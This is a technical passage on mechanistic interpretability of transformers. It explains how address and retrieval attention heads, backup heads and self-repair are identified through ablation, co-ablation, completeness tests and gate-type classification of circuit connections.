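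A decoy can distinguish a divided address from a duplicated one. The decoy is one of the 49 other positions, and it follows an A, as the match does, but has a different token before the A. With a divided address, the intact model puts 0.980 of its attention on the match and 0.018 on the decoy. Removing the second head leaves 0.472 on each, because no head now records the older token. With a duplicated address, even the intact model puts 0.499 on each, and removing the second head leaves 0.472 on each. The second head is therefore necessary for telling the two positions apart when the address is divided, but doesn't help when it is duplicated.

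A swap can also show which token each head writes. The researcher runs a second prompt that differs from the original in only one of the two tokens before the match, then inserts one address head's output from that run into the keys of the original run. The table shows how the match's score changes, assuming each head attends by position alone.

| Arrangement | Previous token differs: first head / second head | Older token differs: first head / second head |
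|---|---|---|
| Divided | −6 / 0 | 0 / −4 |
| Duplicated | −6 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| Packed into the first head | falls / 0 | falls / 0 |

Chen and colleagues instead use logic gates to describe how the effects of several inputs combine, and they proposed sorting connections by running two searches. One search removes signals from a normal run, which finds every input to an AND gate but can miss inputs to an OR gate. The other restores signals to a corrupted run and can miss inputs to an AND gate. An input that only the first search finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only the second finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER.

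To check the sorting, Chen and colleagues removed one or two inputs to the same component in GPT-2 small. Removing a second input added little damage for AND gates but much more for ADDERs. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect. Inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, and inputs to AND gates usually came from heads with different functions. The gate type is a useful hint about whether heads do the same work or different parts of it.

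For address heads, the gate classification is only a hint. Both pairs in the example are ADDERs when the researcher measures the score, but either can look like another gate when the researcher measures attention or loss. Chen and colleagues also warn that ADDER inputs are misclassified if one search keeps many more connections than the other.

### Three previous-token heads and their wiring

All eight second-layer heads in the labelling model of Singh and colleagues retrieve to some degree, and the model also has several address heads. Singh and colleagues used attention patterns to identify three of the eight first-layer heads, numbered 1, 2 and 5, as previous-token heads.

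They then tested the first layer with a pattern-preserving ablation and its reverse, a value-preserving ablation. The second holds the second layer's value vectors fixed and lets attention change, so it isolates damage to the matching. The intact model's accuracy was 99.99 percent.

| First-layer heads removed | Attention held fixed | Values held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
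| the other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| all eight | 55% | 11% |

The first row is good evidence that the three previous-token heads work mainly by guiding attention. The other five mostly affect what the second layer copies, and Head 6 has the strongest such effect. With attention held fixed, removing these five heads does more damage than removing all eight. The previous-token heads may also leave traces in the copied vectors that do harm when the other five heads are missing. Singh and colleagues suspect similar interference, because removing a previous-token head sometimes improved accuracy while attention was fixed.

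The last column also suggests that the list of three is too short. With values held fixed, removing the other five heads lowers accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points, and removing the three lowers it by 30. Removing all eight lowers it by 89 points, far more than the two drops combined, so some of the other five must help with matching once the three are gone. Accuracy does not reveal whether they also help while the three are present, for the same reason that loss did not reveal the second head's contribution in the example.

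To trace the wiring, Singh and colleagues repeated the tests with only one second-layer head active at a time. When they removed single first-layer heads, only Head 2 had a strong effect. They then kept just one head in each layer, which gives 64 possible pairs, and again held the values fixed. These pairs clearly exceeded the 50 percent of random copying:

| First-layer head | Second-layer heads it can guide |
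|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 |

Several retrieval heads can share an address head, and a retrieval head can also use several address heads. Removing heads one at a time identified only one of the three address heads, because the other two compensated for each one removed.

The strongest pair, Head 2 in the first layer and retrieval Head 3 in the second, scored 90 percent. With the whole first layer available, Head 3 scored 98 percent. Head 2 alone therefore preserves about five-sixths of Head 3's advantage over random copying, and the rest of the first layer supplies the remainder.

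These results fit better with each head copying the whole address than with each copying a different part. Each label directly follows the image it belongs to, so a complete address needs only that one image, and all three heads attend to it. Each head alone also supports some retrieval. But the heads may not copy exactly the same features. If each head recorded different aspects of a character's shape more precisely, each would work alone and the combination would work better. Swapping the heads' outputs between prompts with very similar characters could test this.

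Singh and colleagues also compared the causal results with a score computed from the weights. For a first-layer head h and a second-layer head g, the composition score is

‖W_O(h) · W_K(g)‖ / (‖W_O(h)‖ · ‖W_K(g)‖)

W_O is the matrix a head uses to write its output, W_K is the key matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score picked out Head 2 as important for keys, but was much noisier than the ablations. It measures how well one head's output can pass into another's keys, but not whether that output varies between positions on real inputs, which an address must do.

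### Two routes in masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens using the context on both sides, provide a clearer case of division. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained attention-only models of this kind with 16 heads per layer and tested them on blocks of random tokens that appeared twice, with some tokens masked in one copy. The induction score is the increase, in nats, in the log-probability of the right token due to the repetition.

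Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so the first layer has to supply the query as well as the address. A previous-token head records the left neighbour of each position, and a next-token head records the right neighbour. The second layer then attends to a position in the other copy with the same neighbours. The three two-layer models in the table started from different random weights.

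| Model | Induction score | Drop without previous-token head | Drop without next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.59 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| B | 3.54 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| C | 3.88 | 2.47 | 1.88 |

Each removal lowers the score by roughly half, as expected if the heads supply different halves of the address. The two drops add up to slightly more than the whole score, which Catruna and Radoi attribute to both removals disrupting the same copying step.

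The strongest evidence comes from prompts in which the two heads favour different answers. The masked token is between X and Y. One earlier passage, X A Q, matches only on the left and supports the answer A, while another, J B Y, matches only on the right and supports B. Across six models, three with two layers and three with three, the log-probability of A minus that of B was between −0.01 and +0.32, compared with 2.1 to 2.8 when both passages supported A. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A. Duplicate heads could not produce this result, since both would favour the same passage.

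The two parts of the address mostly go to different retrieval heads, with some heads matching mainly on the left neighbour and others mainly on the right. Catruna and Radoi split each retrieval head's attention score into terms, one for each pair of query source and key source. They used versions of the models without layer normalisation so that the terms add exactly. In every retrieval head they selected, the largest term was the one in which a single first-layer head supplied both the query and the key. That term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other term was below 2.4.

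In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, one retrieval head combines both parts of the address, and a position that matches both tokens gets exponentially more attention than a position that matches only one. In the diffusion models, the evidence from the two sides combines largely after the lookup, when the retrieval heads add their outputs. A plain removal test can give similar results for both designs, so a researcher has to examine each retrieval head's attention separately to tell them apart.

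The diffusion models also have weaker heads that record the tokens two places away. Removing one of these heads lowers the score by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. When Catruna and Radoi extended the matching passage from one neighbour on each side to two, the score rose from 2.28 to 4.29. The outer neighbours therefore add about 2 nats, more than the combined drop from removing one weak head on each side. The two experiments are not exact counterparts, but removing heads one at a time seems to understate the importance of these heads as well.

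### Four heads that matter together

In a deeper model, the gap between the effects of removing heads one at a time and removing them together is even larger. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained an eight-layer model on simple stories and a retrieval task. Each retrieval prompt contains a secret code, then other text, then a question asking for the code. During training, Xu tracked how much each head's output at the question varied from prompt to prompt. Four of the 16 first-layer heads stood out because their outputs went from nearly constant to highly varied as the model learned the task.

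| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| all four | 0.151 |
| four others | 0.847 |
| all 16 | 0.129 |

Removing the four heads one at a time lowers performance by 0.366 in total, while removing them together lowers it by 0.692. Removing four other heads from the same layer does no harm, and removing the whole layer is hardly worse than removing the chosen four. The four heads are therefore important as a group, and testing them only one at a time would have understated their combined effect.

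Xu concludes that no single head of the four is sufficient, but the removals cannot establish this because they don't test what a head can do alone. They show only that the model can work, though less well, without any one of the heads. The four could be near-duplicates of unequal strength, or each could supply part of the signal. The gap between 0.366 and 0.692 is compatible with both possibilities, as the worked example shows.

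At the question, these heads put between 14 and 27 percent of their attention directly on the code, while no other first-layer head exceeded about 6 percent. They therefore read the answer themselves instead of labelling it for a later head, so they are also not address heads in the usual sense. The task probably allows this because the codes come from a fixed list of 512 words, so a head can attend to any word on that list. If a prompt contained several codes with different names, a head would need an address to select the right one.

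The location of the circuit varied between training runs, even with the same architecture and task. In five other runs with different random starting weights, Xu's method picked heads in the sixth to eighth layers. In one of these runs, removing the heads it had picked lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the four first-layer heads picked in the original run lowered accuracy to 0.251, although the method had not picked them in this run.

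### An order for the tests

In a two-layer model with eight first-layer heads, removing each head, removing each pair and keeping only one head at a time takes 44 runs, plus one with all eight heads removed and one with the model intact. Each run gives the attention of every second-layer head, so the same set of runs can trace the connections to all of them.

1. **Separate the routes.** The researcher holds the second layer's values fixed and removes each first-layer head from the keys, from the queries, and from both. Only the effect through the keys concerns the address. A head that affects only the queries may still belong in the circuit, but with a different job.
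2. **Remove heads singly, in pairs and all together.** If removing a pair changes the match's score by the sum of the separate changes, the heads contribute independently to the score. A large effect from removing all eight heads, after small effects from every pair, means that three or more heads share the work.
3. **Keep each head alone.** This reveals duplicates that single removals hide, as it did for Singh and colleagues. A head that fails alone may still write a necessary part of a divided address.
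4. **Add decoys and swap outputs.** Prompts with partial matches show whether the heads record different tokens. Swaps between prompts that differ in one token show which token each head records. If no single swap has an effect, the researcher should swap several heads at once.
5. **Read attention before loss.** The most direct measure is the difference in score between the match and a rival. The attention weights come next, then the margin, and finally the loss.

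Layer normalisation complicates the second step, because removing one head's output rescales everything else in the vector. In models that use it, small departures from an exact sum are therefore weak evidence of interaction.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) illustrates what the last two steps can reveal. The paper studies models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight entries and a question about one of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing the output of the three linear-attention layers just before the layer that first performs the lookup reduced that layer's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent because later layers recovered the answer. A two-layer model has no later attention layer, but a second retrieval head that uses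 a different address head can hide the damage in a similar way.

Swapping outputs between prompts revealed an effect that accuracy measurements had not shown. Zeng and colleagues replaced the output of the same three layers at the last position with their output from a prompt that asked about another entry, and the model gave that entry's value in 99 percent of cases. Swapping any one of the three layers alone never changed the answer. They call these layers an "Address block", but the block mainly supplies the query. They showed this by combining queries from one run with keys from another and measuring the logarithm of the attention on the correct entry minus the average logarithm for the other entries. This difference fell from 5.45 to 1.36 when the queries came from a run without the block, but only to 4.80 when the keys did. The same method works in a two-layer model, where it distinguishes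 a head that writes addresses from one that helps form the query.

Attention can also change while the answer stays the same. Granite4.0-7B performs its lookup in two layers. When Zeng and colleagues swapped only the signal that guides the first layer, that layer put 0.80 of its attention on the new entry, but the model's answer changed in 3 percent of cases. Swapping the signals for both layers changed every answer.

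## Finding backup heads that act only after damage

Ablating one head can change what later heads do. When these changes offset part of the damage, researchers call the effect self-repair. Backup heads, which take over when another head is ablated, are the clearest case. The remove-one and keep-one tests for retrieval heads can both miss a backup because they leave the first layer undamaged.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablate a head and measure self-repair as the head's direct effect minus the resulting drop in the correct token's logit. The direct effect is the head's own contribution to that logit. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit drops by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

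### Which heads can compensate for which

In an attention-only model with two layers, the architecture determines where self-repair can happen. Write w for the direction in the residual stream that separates the correct answer from its competitor. At the last position, e is the embedding, oₕ is the output of first-layer head h, and r_g is the output of second-layer head g. The margin is

m = w · (e + Σₕ oₕ + Σ_g r_g) / N

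where N is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the vector.

First-layer heads read only embeddings, so ablating other heads cannot change their outputs. Second-layer heads do not read one another's outputs, so removing one leaves every other head's output unchanged. With N fixed, the removal lowers the margin by exactly w · r_g / N, regardless of which other second-layer heads are missing.

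Only second-layer heads can respond to damage, and only to damage in the first layer. To take over a lookup, a second-layer head has to move its attention to the right position. If its attention weights stay fixed, its output is a weighted sum of the vectors in the residual stream, so removing a first-layer head only subtracts whatever that head supplied. The margin may rise if the subtracted part favoured the wrong answer, but no head has taken over the lookup.

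| Head removed | Other head | Can the other head's output change? | Effect of then ablating the other head |
|---|---|---|---|
| first layer | first layer | no | can grow or shrink, through second-layer attention |
| first layer | second layer | yes | can grow or shrink |
| second layer | first layer | no | can grow or shrink, because its output has lost one reader |
| second layer | second layer | no | exactly the same, with N fixed |

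The first row shows that a head can become more important without changing. In the earlier example of a divided address in a 50-position input, removing the second address head lowers attention on the match by 0.106 when the first is present and by 0.507 when the first has been removed. The second head adds 4 to the score of the match in both cases. A larger ablation effect after damage is therefore not enough to show that a head responded to the damage.

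### A takeover in two layers

In an invented example of how a takeover could work, the input has 50 positions, one of which is the match. Address head a gives the match a score of 6 in retrieval head 1. It also gives the first position, a start marker that contributes nothing to the answer, a score of 10 in retrieval head 2. Retrieval head 2 therefore puts nearly all its attention on the start marker. Address head b gives the match a score of 6 in retrieval head 2. All other scores are 0. Each retrieval head adds 4 times its attention weight to the logit of the token it attends to, and the competing answer is at one of the other positions.

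| Removed | Head 1's attention on the match | Head 2's attention on the match | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.89 | 0.02 | 3.63 |
| address head a | 0.02 | 0.89 | 3.56 |
| address head b | 0.89 | below 0.001 | 3.56 |
| retrieval head 1 | – | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| retrieval head 2 | 0.89 | – | 3.56 |
| address heads a and b | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| address head a and retrieval head 2 | 0.02 | – | 0 |

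Retrieval head 2 can compensate for the loss of address head a, but not for the loss of retrieval head 1. Removing a disables retrieval head 1, but it also stops a from interfering with retrieval head 2, which then finds the match through the address that b already writes, so the margin hardly changes. Removing retrieval head 1 directly is much more harmful because retrieval head 2's input stays the same and it keeps attending to the start marker.

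A keep-one test would also miss retrieval head 2. If it is the only retrieval head left and the first layer is intact, the margin is 0.07.

### Apparent takeover within the second layer

Second-layer heads can still seem to compensate for one another, for two reasons that involve no change in any head's output.

The first is normalisation. N is proportional to the length of the final vector. Heads that favour the same answer tend to write in similar directions, so zeroing one usually shortens the vector, lowers N and scales up everything that remains. For a last-layer head with direct effect d, the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive reduces under zero ablation to

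new logit = (N / N′) · (old logit − d)

where N′ is the factor after the ablation. Suppose the old logit is 10, d is 0.5 and N/N′ is 1.02. The new logit is 9.69, so the drop is 0.31 instead of 0.5, and normalisation has repaired more than a third of the damage. The same factor does much less for a small margin. If the margin was 3 and the head contributed 0.5, the new margin is 2.55, a drop of 0.45.

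Rushing and Nanda observed this kind of repair in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no attention or MLP layer follows the ablated head. They measured N/N′ for one head there, on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio exceeded 1 on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75 percent with mean ablation and on 90.66 percent with resampling. Across several models, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough guide because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

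Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so apart from any fixed bias it cannot change which answer ranks first. It can hide part of a head's contribution, but if ablating the head changes the top answer, rescaling cannot change it back.

The second reason is that the loss saturates, as described earlier. In the four-head model, removing head 2 destroys 0.3 percent of the loss benefit when head 1 is present and a further 15.7 percent when head 1 has already been removed. Head 2 adds 2 to the margin in both cases, but it looks like a backup if only the loss is measured.

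### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, in which three primary heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues removed all three heads at once to check for copies they had missed, and the margin fell by only 5 percent. They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the margin and labelled eight of them backups, using a cutoff of 2 percent.

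Gong and colleagues repeated the removal using zeros instead of means, which lowered the margin by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from removing each head separately. They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after removing the primary heads |
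|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

Gong and colleagues attribute the small drop to the eight backups, but by their figures the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads by 1.16.

Part of the other half comes from heads that suppress the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in this circuit to two negative heads, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. When the primary heads are removed, the negative heads attend less to the correct name and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend more to it and promote it. Both groups respond by changing their attention, which is also the only way one head can take over another's function in a two-layer model. However, a negative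 head that suppresses the correct name less has not taken over the primary heads' function.

The architecture also raises a doubt about two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7 (the first number is the layer). The primary heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. A head's output doesn't depend on other heads in its layer or on later layers, so removing the three primary heads cannot change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by their influence after the removal, not by how much that influence had grown, so a head that behaved the same throughout could qualify. The eight also vary in behavior. Four resemble the primary heads, two copy both names equally, and 9.7 attends to the wrong name and lowers its logit.

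### Self-repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared every layer's direct effect before and after. A later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

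Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

They also use a simple example to distinguish cancellation from takeover. Suppose an early part contributes x to a result. If a later part always cancels that contribution, the result is 0 with or without the early part. If the later part instead contributes nothing while the early part works and supplies x when the early part is ablated, the result is always x. Ablating the early part has no effect on the result in either case, but the later part takes over only in the second.

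Rushing and Nanda extended the search from whole layers to single heads and from factual statements to ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes overshooting the original effect. It came partly from normalisation and partly from small sets of MLP neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head. An attention-only model has no MLP neurons. They also remark, without giving measurements, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

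### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, starts from a set P of primary heads that the researcher supplies. For every other head u, it has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
3. Remove all of P together and record the logits of this damaged model.
4. Remove u as well and record the further change, δ(u | P).
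5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second, and rank the heads by the result.

The score is

growth(u | P) = E(δ(u | P)) − E(δ(u))

and the size of a change δ is

E(δ) = average over prompts of Σₜ p(t) · (δ(t) − δ̄)²

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, and δ̄ is the average of δ weighted by these probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the logit changes under the intact model's predictions. It excludes any shift common to all logits, since such a shift does not affect the output.

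When there are only two possible answers, E equals p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of the correct answer and d is the change in margin. In the invented two-layer example, the intact margin of 3.63 gives p = 0.974. Removing retrieval head 2 changes the margin by 0.07 when address head a is present and by 3.56 when it is absent, so retrieval head 2 has a growth of 0.32. Address head b has the same growth, and retrieval head 1 has a growth of −0.32.

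The weights p(t) come from the intact model in both measurements, so a saturated loss cannot create growth. But squaring the change discards its sign. Suppose P is retrieval head 1. Ablating address head a then changes the margin by 3.49, compared with 0.07 in the intact model, so head a gets a large growth score. But this ablation improves the margin, because it lets retrieval head 2 find the match. A researcher should therefore check the sign of the margin change before calling a high-scoring head a backup.

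### Why the intact model may not be enough

The case for measuring twice rests on a small constructed model. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let b be the activity of a backup, which is 1 unless it is ablated. The model's answer depends on

q + (1 − q) · b

When q is 1, the formula equals 1 for any value of b, so ablating the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect. An irrelevant head that is equally active but missing from the formula gives the same measurements. Any score based on a head's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore give both heads the same value. When q is 0, the formula reduces to b, so the output depends entirely on the backup.

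The growth score also captures interactions among several heads. Gong and colleagues prove that the change from δ(u) to δ(u | P) is exactly the sum of all interactions between u and any combination of heads in P. Pairing u with one primary head at a time would miss interactions involving three or more heads.

### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with the three primary heads as P. The other 141 heads were candidates, and the eight documented backups were the targets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup candidate.

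| Ranking | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after removing P | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two | 0.941 |
| Growth, with matched wrong heads as P | 0.40 |

The last row uses the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the primary set in damage to the margin, change in output and depth. With these sets removed, the method ranked the backups slightly worse than chance. The high score therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. P need not be complete, since one primary head alone gave a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads lowered the score to 0.74.

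Despite an area of 0.941, the eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight documented backups among the 141 candidates. Some of the other four top-ranked heads may be real backups that went unlabeled because the original list depended on a cutoff.

A causal test gives stronger evidence. After removing the primary heads, Gong and colleagues froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the damage. This lowered the margin by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the eight documented backups. Adding the top-ranked heads to the circuit also roughly halved its incompleteness.

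Normalisation does not explain the result. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors throughout the model, the area rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads became negative.

The intact model reveals more about the backups than the comparison with 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how much they attended to the correct name in the intact model gave 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity tracked that of the primary heads gave 0.93. The backups in GPT-2 small are not completely dormant, so the intact model contains evidence of them that the constructed example rules out. Ranking by attention requires knowing which position a backup should attend to, which a researcher usually knows in a retrieval task. This method would fail for retrieval head 2 in the constructed example, which puts no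 more attention on the match than an even spread would.

The evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four types of primary set, the rank correlation between growth and the repair each head carried was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the top four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by growth. This did more damage in every model than removing the same four with ten random heads, but choosing the ten with a gradient-based method did slightly more damage on average.

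### Running the method on a two-layer retrieval model

Gong and colleagues tested only models with 12 or more layers, so the outcomes below are predictions from the derivation, not published results. In a model with eight heads per layer, 137 runs (one intact, 16 with a single head removed and 120 with a pair removed) are enough to calculate how much each head's effect grows after any other head is removed. Each larger primary set adds one run with the whole set removed and one for each remaining head.

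1. **Record the intact run.** The researcher saves all head outputs, attention weights and normalisation factors, then holds the normalisation factors fixed in later runs. The published code of Singh and colleagues is convenient for this, because it returns every intermediate value and lets a researcher overwrite any of them in a second run.
2. **Test pairs of second-layer heads.** Their growth has to be zero apart from rounding. Any other result means there is an error in the code. Repeating the runs with normalisation free shows how much apparent repair it creates.
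3. **Remove address heads, singly and as a group.** Positive growth can now appear in either layer. Group removals matter because several heads may write the same address.
4. **Freeze the output of each head that gained importance.** With the address head still missing, the researcher resets the other head to its intact output. In the invented example, this lowers the margin from 3.56 to 0.07 for retrieval head 2, which did respond to the damage. For address head b it changes nothing, because b's output was the same all along.
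5. **Freeze only the attention of each retrieval head that responded.** If the head took over the lookup, restoring its intact attention weights should remove most of its gain.

A backup retrieval head needs a second usable address and something that keeps it from using that address while the model is intact, so the derivation does not predict a backup in every two-layer model. The Redwood models with one previous-token head and one induction head probably lack both. In a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis reported that the previous-token head dominated the induction head's matching, which leaves little else for another head to use.

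Results from larger models also suggest that backups for previous-token heads are uncommon, though the evidence is weak. Xu removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and nine from OLMo 1B, and accuracy on repeated random tokens fell to zero in both. Removing random heads did not lower it. But the intact models scored only 4.05 and 1.00 percent, so accuracy had little room to fall, and a backup could have restored part of the margin without making the right token the top prediction. The removed heads may also have included any backups.

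The labelling model of Singh and colleagues would be a better place to look for backup heads because it has three previous-token heads and eight retrieval heads. Removing previous-token Head 2 should make Heads 1 and 5 more important, but freezing their outputs should change nothing. When retrieval Head 3 is removed, every other retrieval head should show zero growth, even if accuracy falls faster with each further removal. All eight retrieval heads already favour the correct label in the intact model, so a fully dormant head is unlikely. A weaker head could still shift more attention to the correct label after an address head is removed, and the fourth and fifth steps would detect that.

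## Testing completeness by damaging circuit and model alike

A circuit that omits a fully dormant backup head can still match the intact model's score, because the backup contributes nothing until another head fails. To detect the omission, a researcher has to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and compare them again.

The researcher chooses a set K of heads in the circuit and measures F(C∖K) and F(M∖K), the scores of the circuit and the model without K, on the same prompts. The absolute difference is the incompleteness score for that K. Both measurements must use the same replacement values, or the difference would partly reflect the replacements. The researcher repeats this for other sets and reports the largest difference, because a complete circuit must match the model after every removal.

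### The four-head example

The four heads in the earlier example add 4, 2, 1 and 1 to the margin. If the proposed circuit contains only head 1, the set K can be either empty or head 1 alone.

| Removed from both | Circuit's margin | Model's margin | Circuit's loss | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| head 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.693 | 0.018 |

Measured by loss, the circuit is faithful but badly incomplete. It recovers 97.4 percent of the loss when nothing is removed. Removing head 1 from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model keeps a margin of 4 and 97.4 percent of its loss benefit.

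The difference in margin, however, is 4 in both rows, because the three omitted heads add 4 regardless of what else is missing. When contributions simply add, the completeness test gives no information beyond the faithfulness test. It does give new information when the score saturates, as the loss does, or when heads interact, as address heads do through the softmax.

Adding heads to the circuit quickly makes its faithfulness almost perfect, but the worst mismatch shrinks slowly. This mismatch occurs when K is the whole circuit, and the table gives it as a share of the reduction in loss from all four heads.

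| Circuit | Loss recovered | Worst mismatch in loss | Mismatch in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| head 1 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 4 |
| heads 1 and 2 | 99.7% | 81.7% | 2 |
| heads 1, 2 and 3 | 99.9% | 54.8% | 1 |
| all four | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A circuit that recovers 99.9 percent of the loss can still leave out a head that, working alone, provides more than half of the benefit.

### Choosing which heads to remove

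A circuit of 6 heads has 2⁶, or 64, subsets, including the empty set and the whole circuit. Testing them all takes at most 128 runs, one of the circuit and one of the model for each subset.

A two-layer attention-only model needs far fewer runs, because a researcher can save the second-layer heads' outputs from one run and calculate the effect of removing any of them. Only the first-layer subsets need separate runs. If the circuit has three heads in each layer, there are eight first-layer subsets, so eight runs of the circuit and eight of the full model cover all 64 comparisons. If the circuit is made of connections instead of heads, the search grows quickly, since 20 connections have more than a million subsets.

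The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has about 67 million subsets, so they sampled them in three ways.

They drew ten subsets at random, with every subset equally likely. Such a subset contains about half of the circuit's heads on average, and removing that many may be enough to break both the circuit and the model. Random draws can also miss a specific weakness. If a mismatch appears only when four particular heads are removed and four others remain, one subset in 256 meets that condition, so ten draws have about a 4 percent chance of including one.

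They removed all the heads with one function at once, such as the three primary heads that copy the correct name. If the model has substitutes outside the circuit, the model should keep working while the circuit fails. Removing only some of the heads that share a function can be uninformative. Gao and Gao found that removing six of the roughly twenty writer heads, which write a sentence's class into the label that follows it, did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

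The greedy search starts with an empty K. Each step draws ten heads at random from the rest of the circuit and adds the one with the largest effect to K. The paper describes the search as maximising incompleteness, but its pseudocode selects the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. A greedy search can also miss a pair of heads when removing either one alone has no effect, because its first step then has no basis for choosing either.

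The random and role-based subsets gave only small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search, however, found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the intact margin of 3.56. The sets it found mixed several roles, so Wang and colleagues could not easily say what the circuit lacked. One set, for example, contained two primary heads, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

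They ran the same tests on a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the negative heads, which lower the correct name's logit. This circuit's margin was closer to the intact model's, differing by 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But after random or role-based removals, the damaged model kept a much higher margin than the damaged circuit, which showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Under the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly. The extra heads therefore belonged in the explanation, but it was still unfinished with them included.

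Another option is to limit the size of K. The 26-head circuit has 2,951 non-empty subsets of at most three heads, a manageable number. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets the same limit in a related search for sets of parts that block a behaviour. Even with this limit, that search was the slowest of the three procedures the paper compared.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Removing subsets can show that a circuit is incomplete, but not why the circuit search missed something. Chen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) trace most incompleteness to the OR gates introduced earlier, where any one of several inputs is enough.

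Of the two searches used to sort connections, one corrupts signals in a working run, much like the remove-one test for retrieval heads, and the other repairs signals in a corrupted run, much like the keep-one test. The table shows why each search can miss connections, for a part of the model with two equally strong inputs.

| Gate | Output with both inputs | With one | With neither | Change from corrupting one | Change from repairing one |
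|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most published searches use only corruption, which misses inputs to OR gates, so they tend to miss duplicates. Repair misses inputs to AND gates instead.

How much a search misses also depends on its method. A greedy search that corrupts signals in turn discards the first input it tests to an OR gate, since the second still works. It then has to keep the second, so the order of the search decides which input enters the circuit. A gradient estimate measures each input while all the others are intact, so it finds neither. A learned mask, trained to keep the answer correct with as few connections as possible, keeps one input and drops the other.

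The same reasoning explains why small circuits are often incomplete. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every input to the AND gates and ADDERs but only one to each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes their removal test contains every input to the OR gates and ADDERs but only one to each AND gate. Combining both interventions recovers every input to all three kinds of gate.

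Each gate has a counterpart in retrieval.

Duplicate retrieval heads form an OR gate when the score is accuracy and any one of them can find the answer. In the four-head model, removing a single head raises the loss by at most 0.018, so a search with a threshold of 0.1 would discard all four. Restoring any one head after all four are removed lowers the loss by at least 0.38, so a search that tested heads this way would keep all four at the same threshold.

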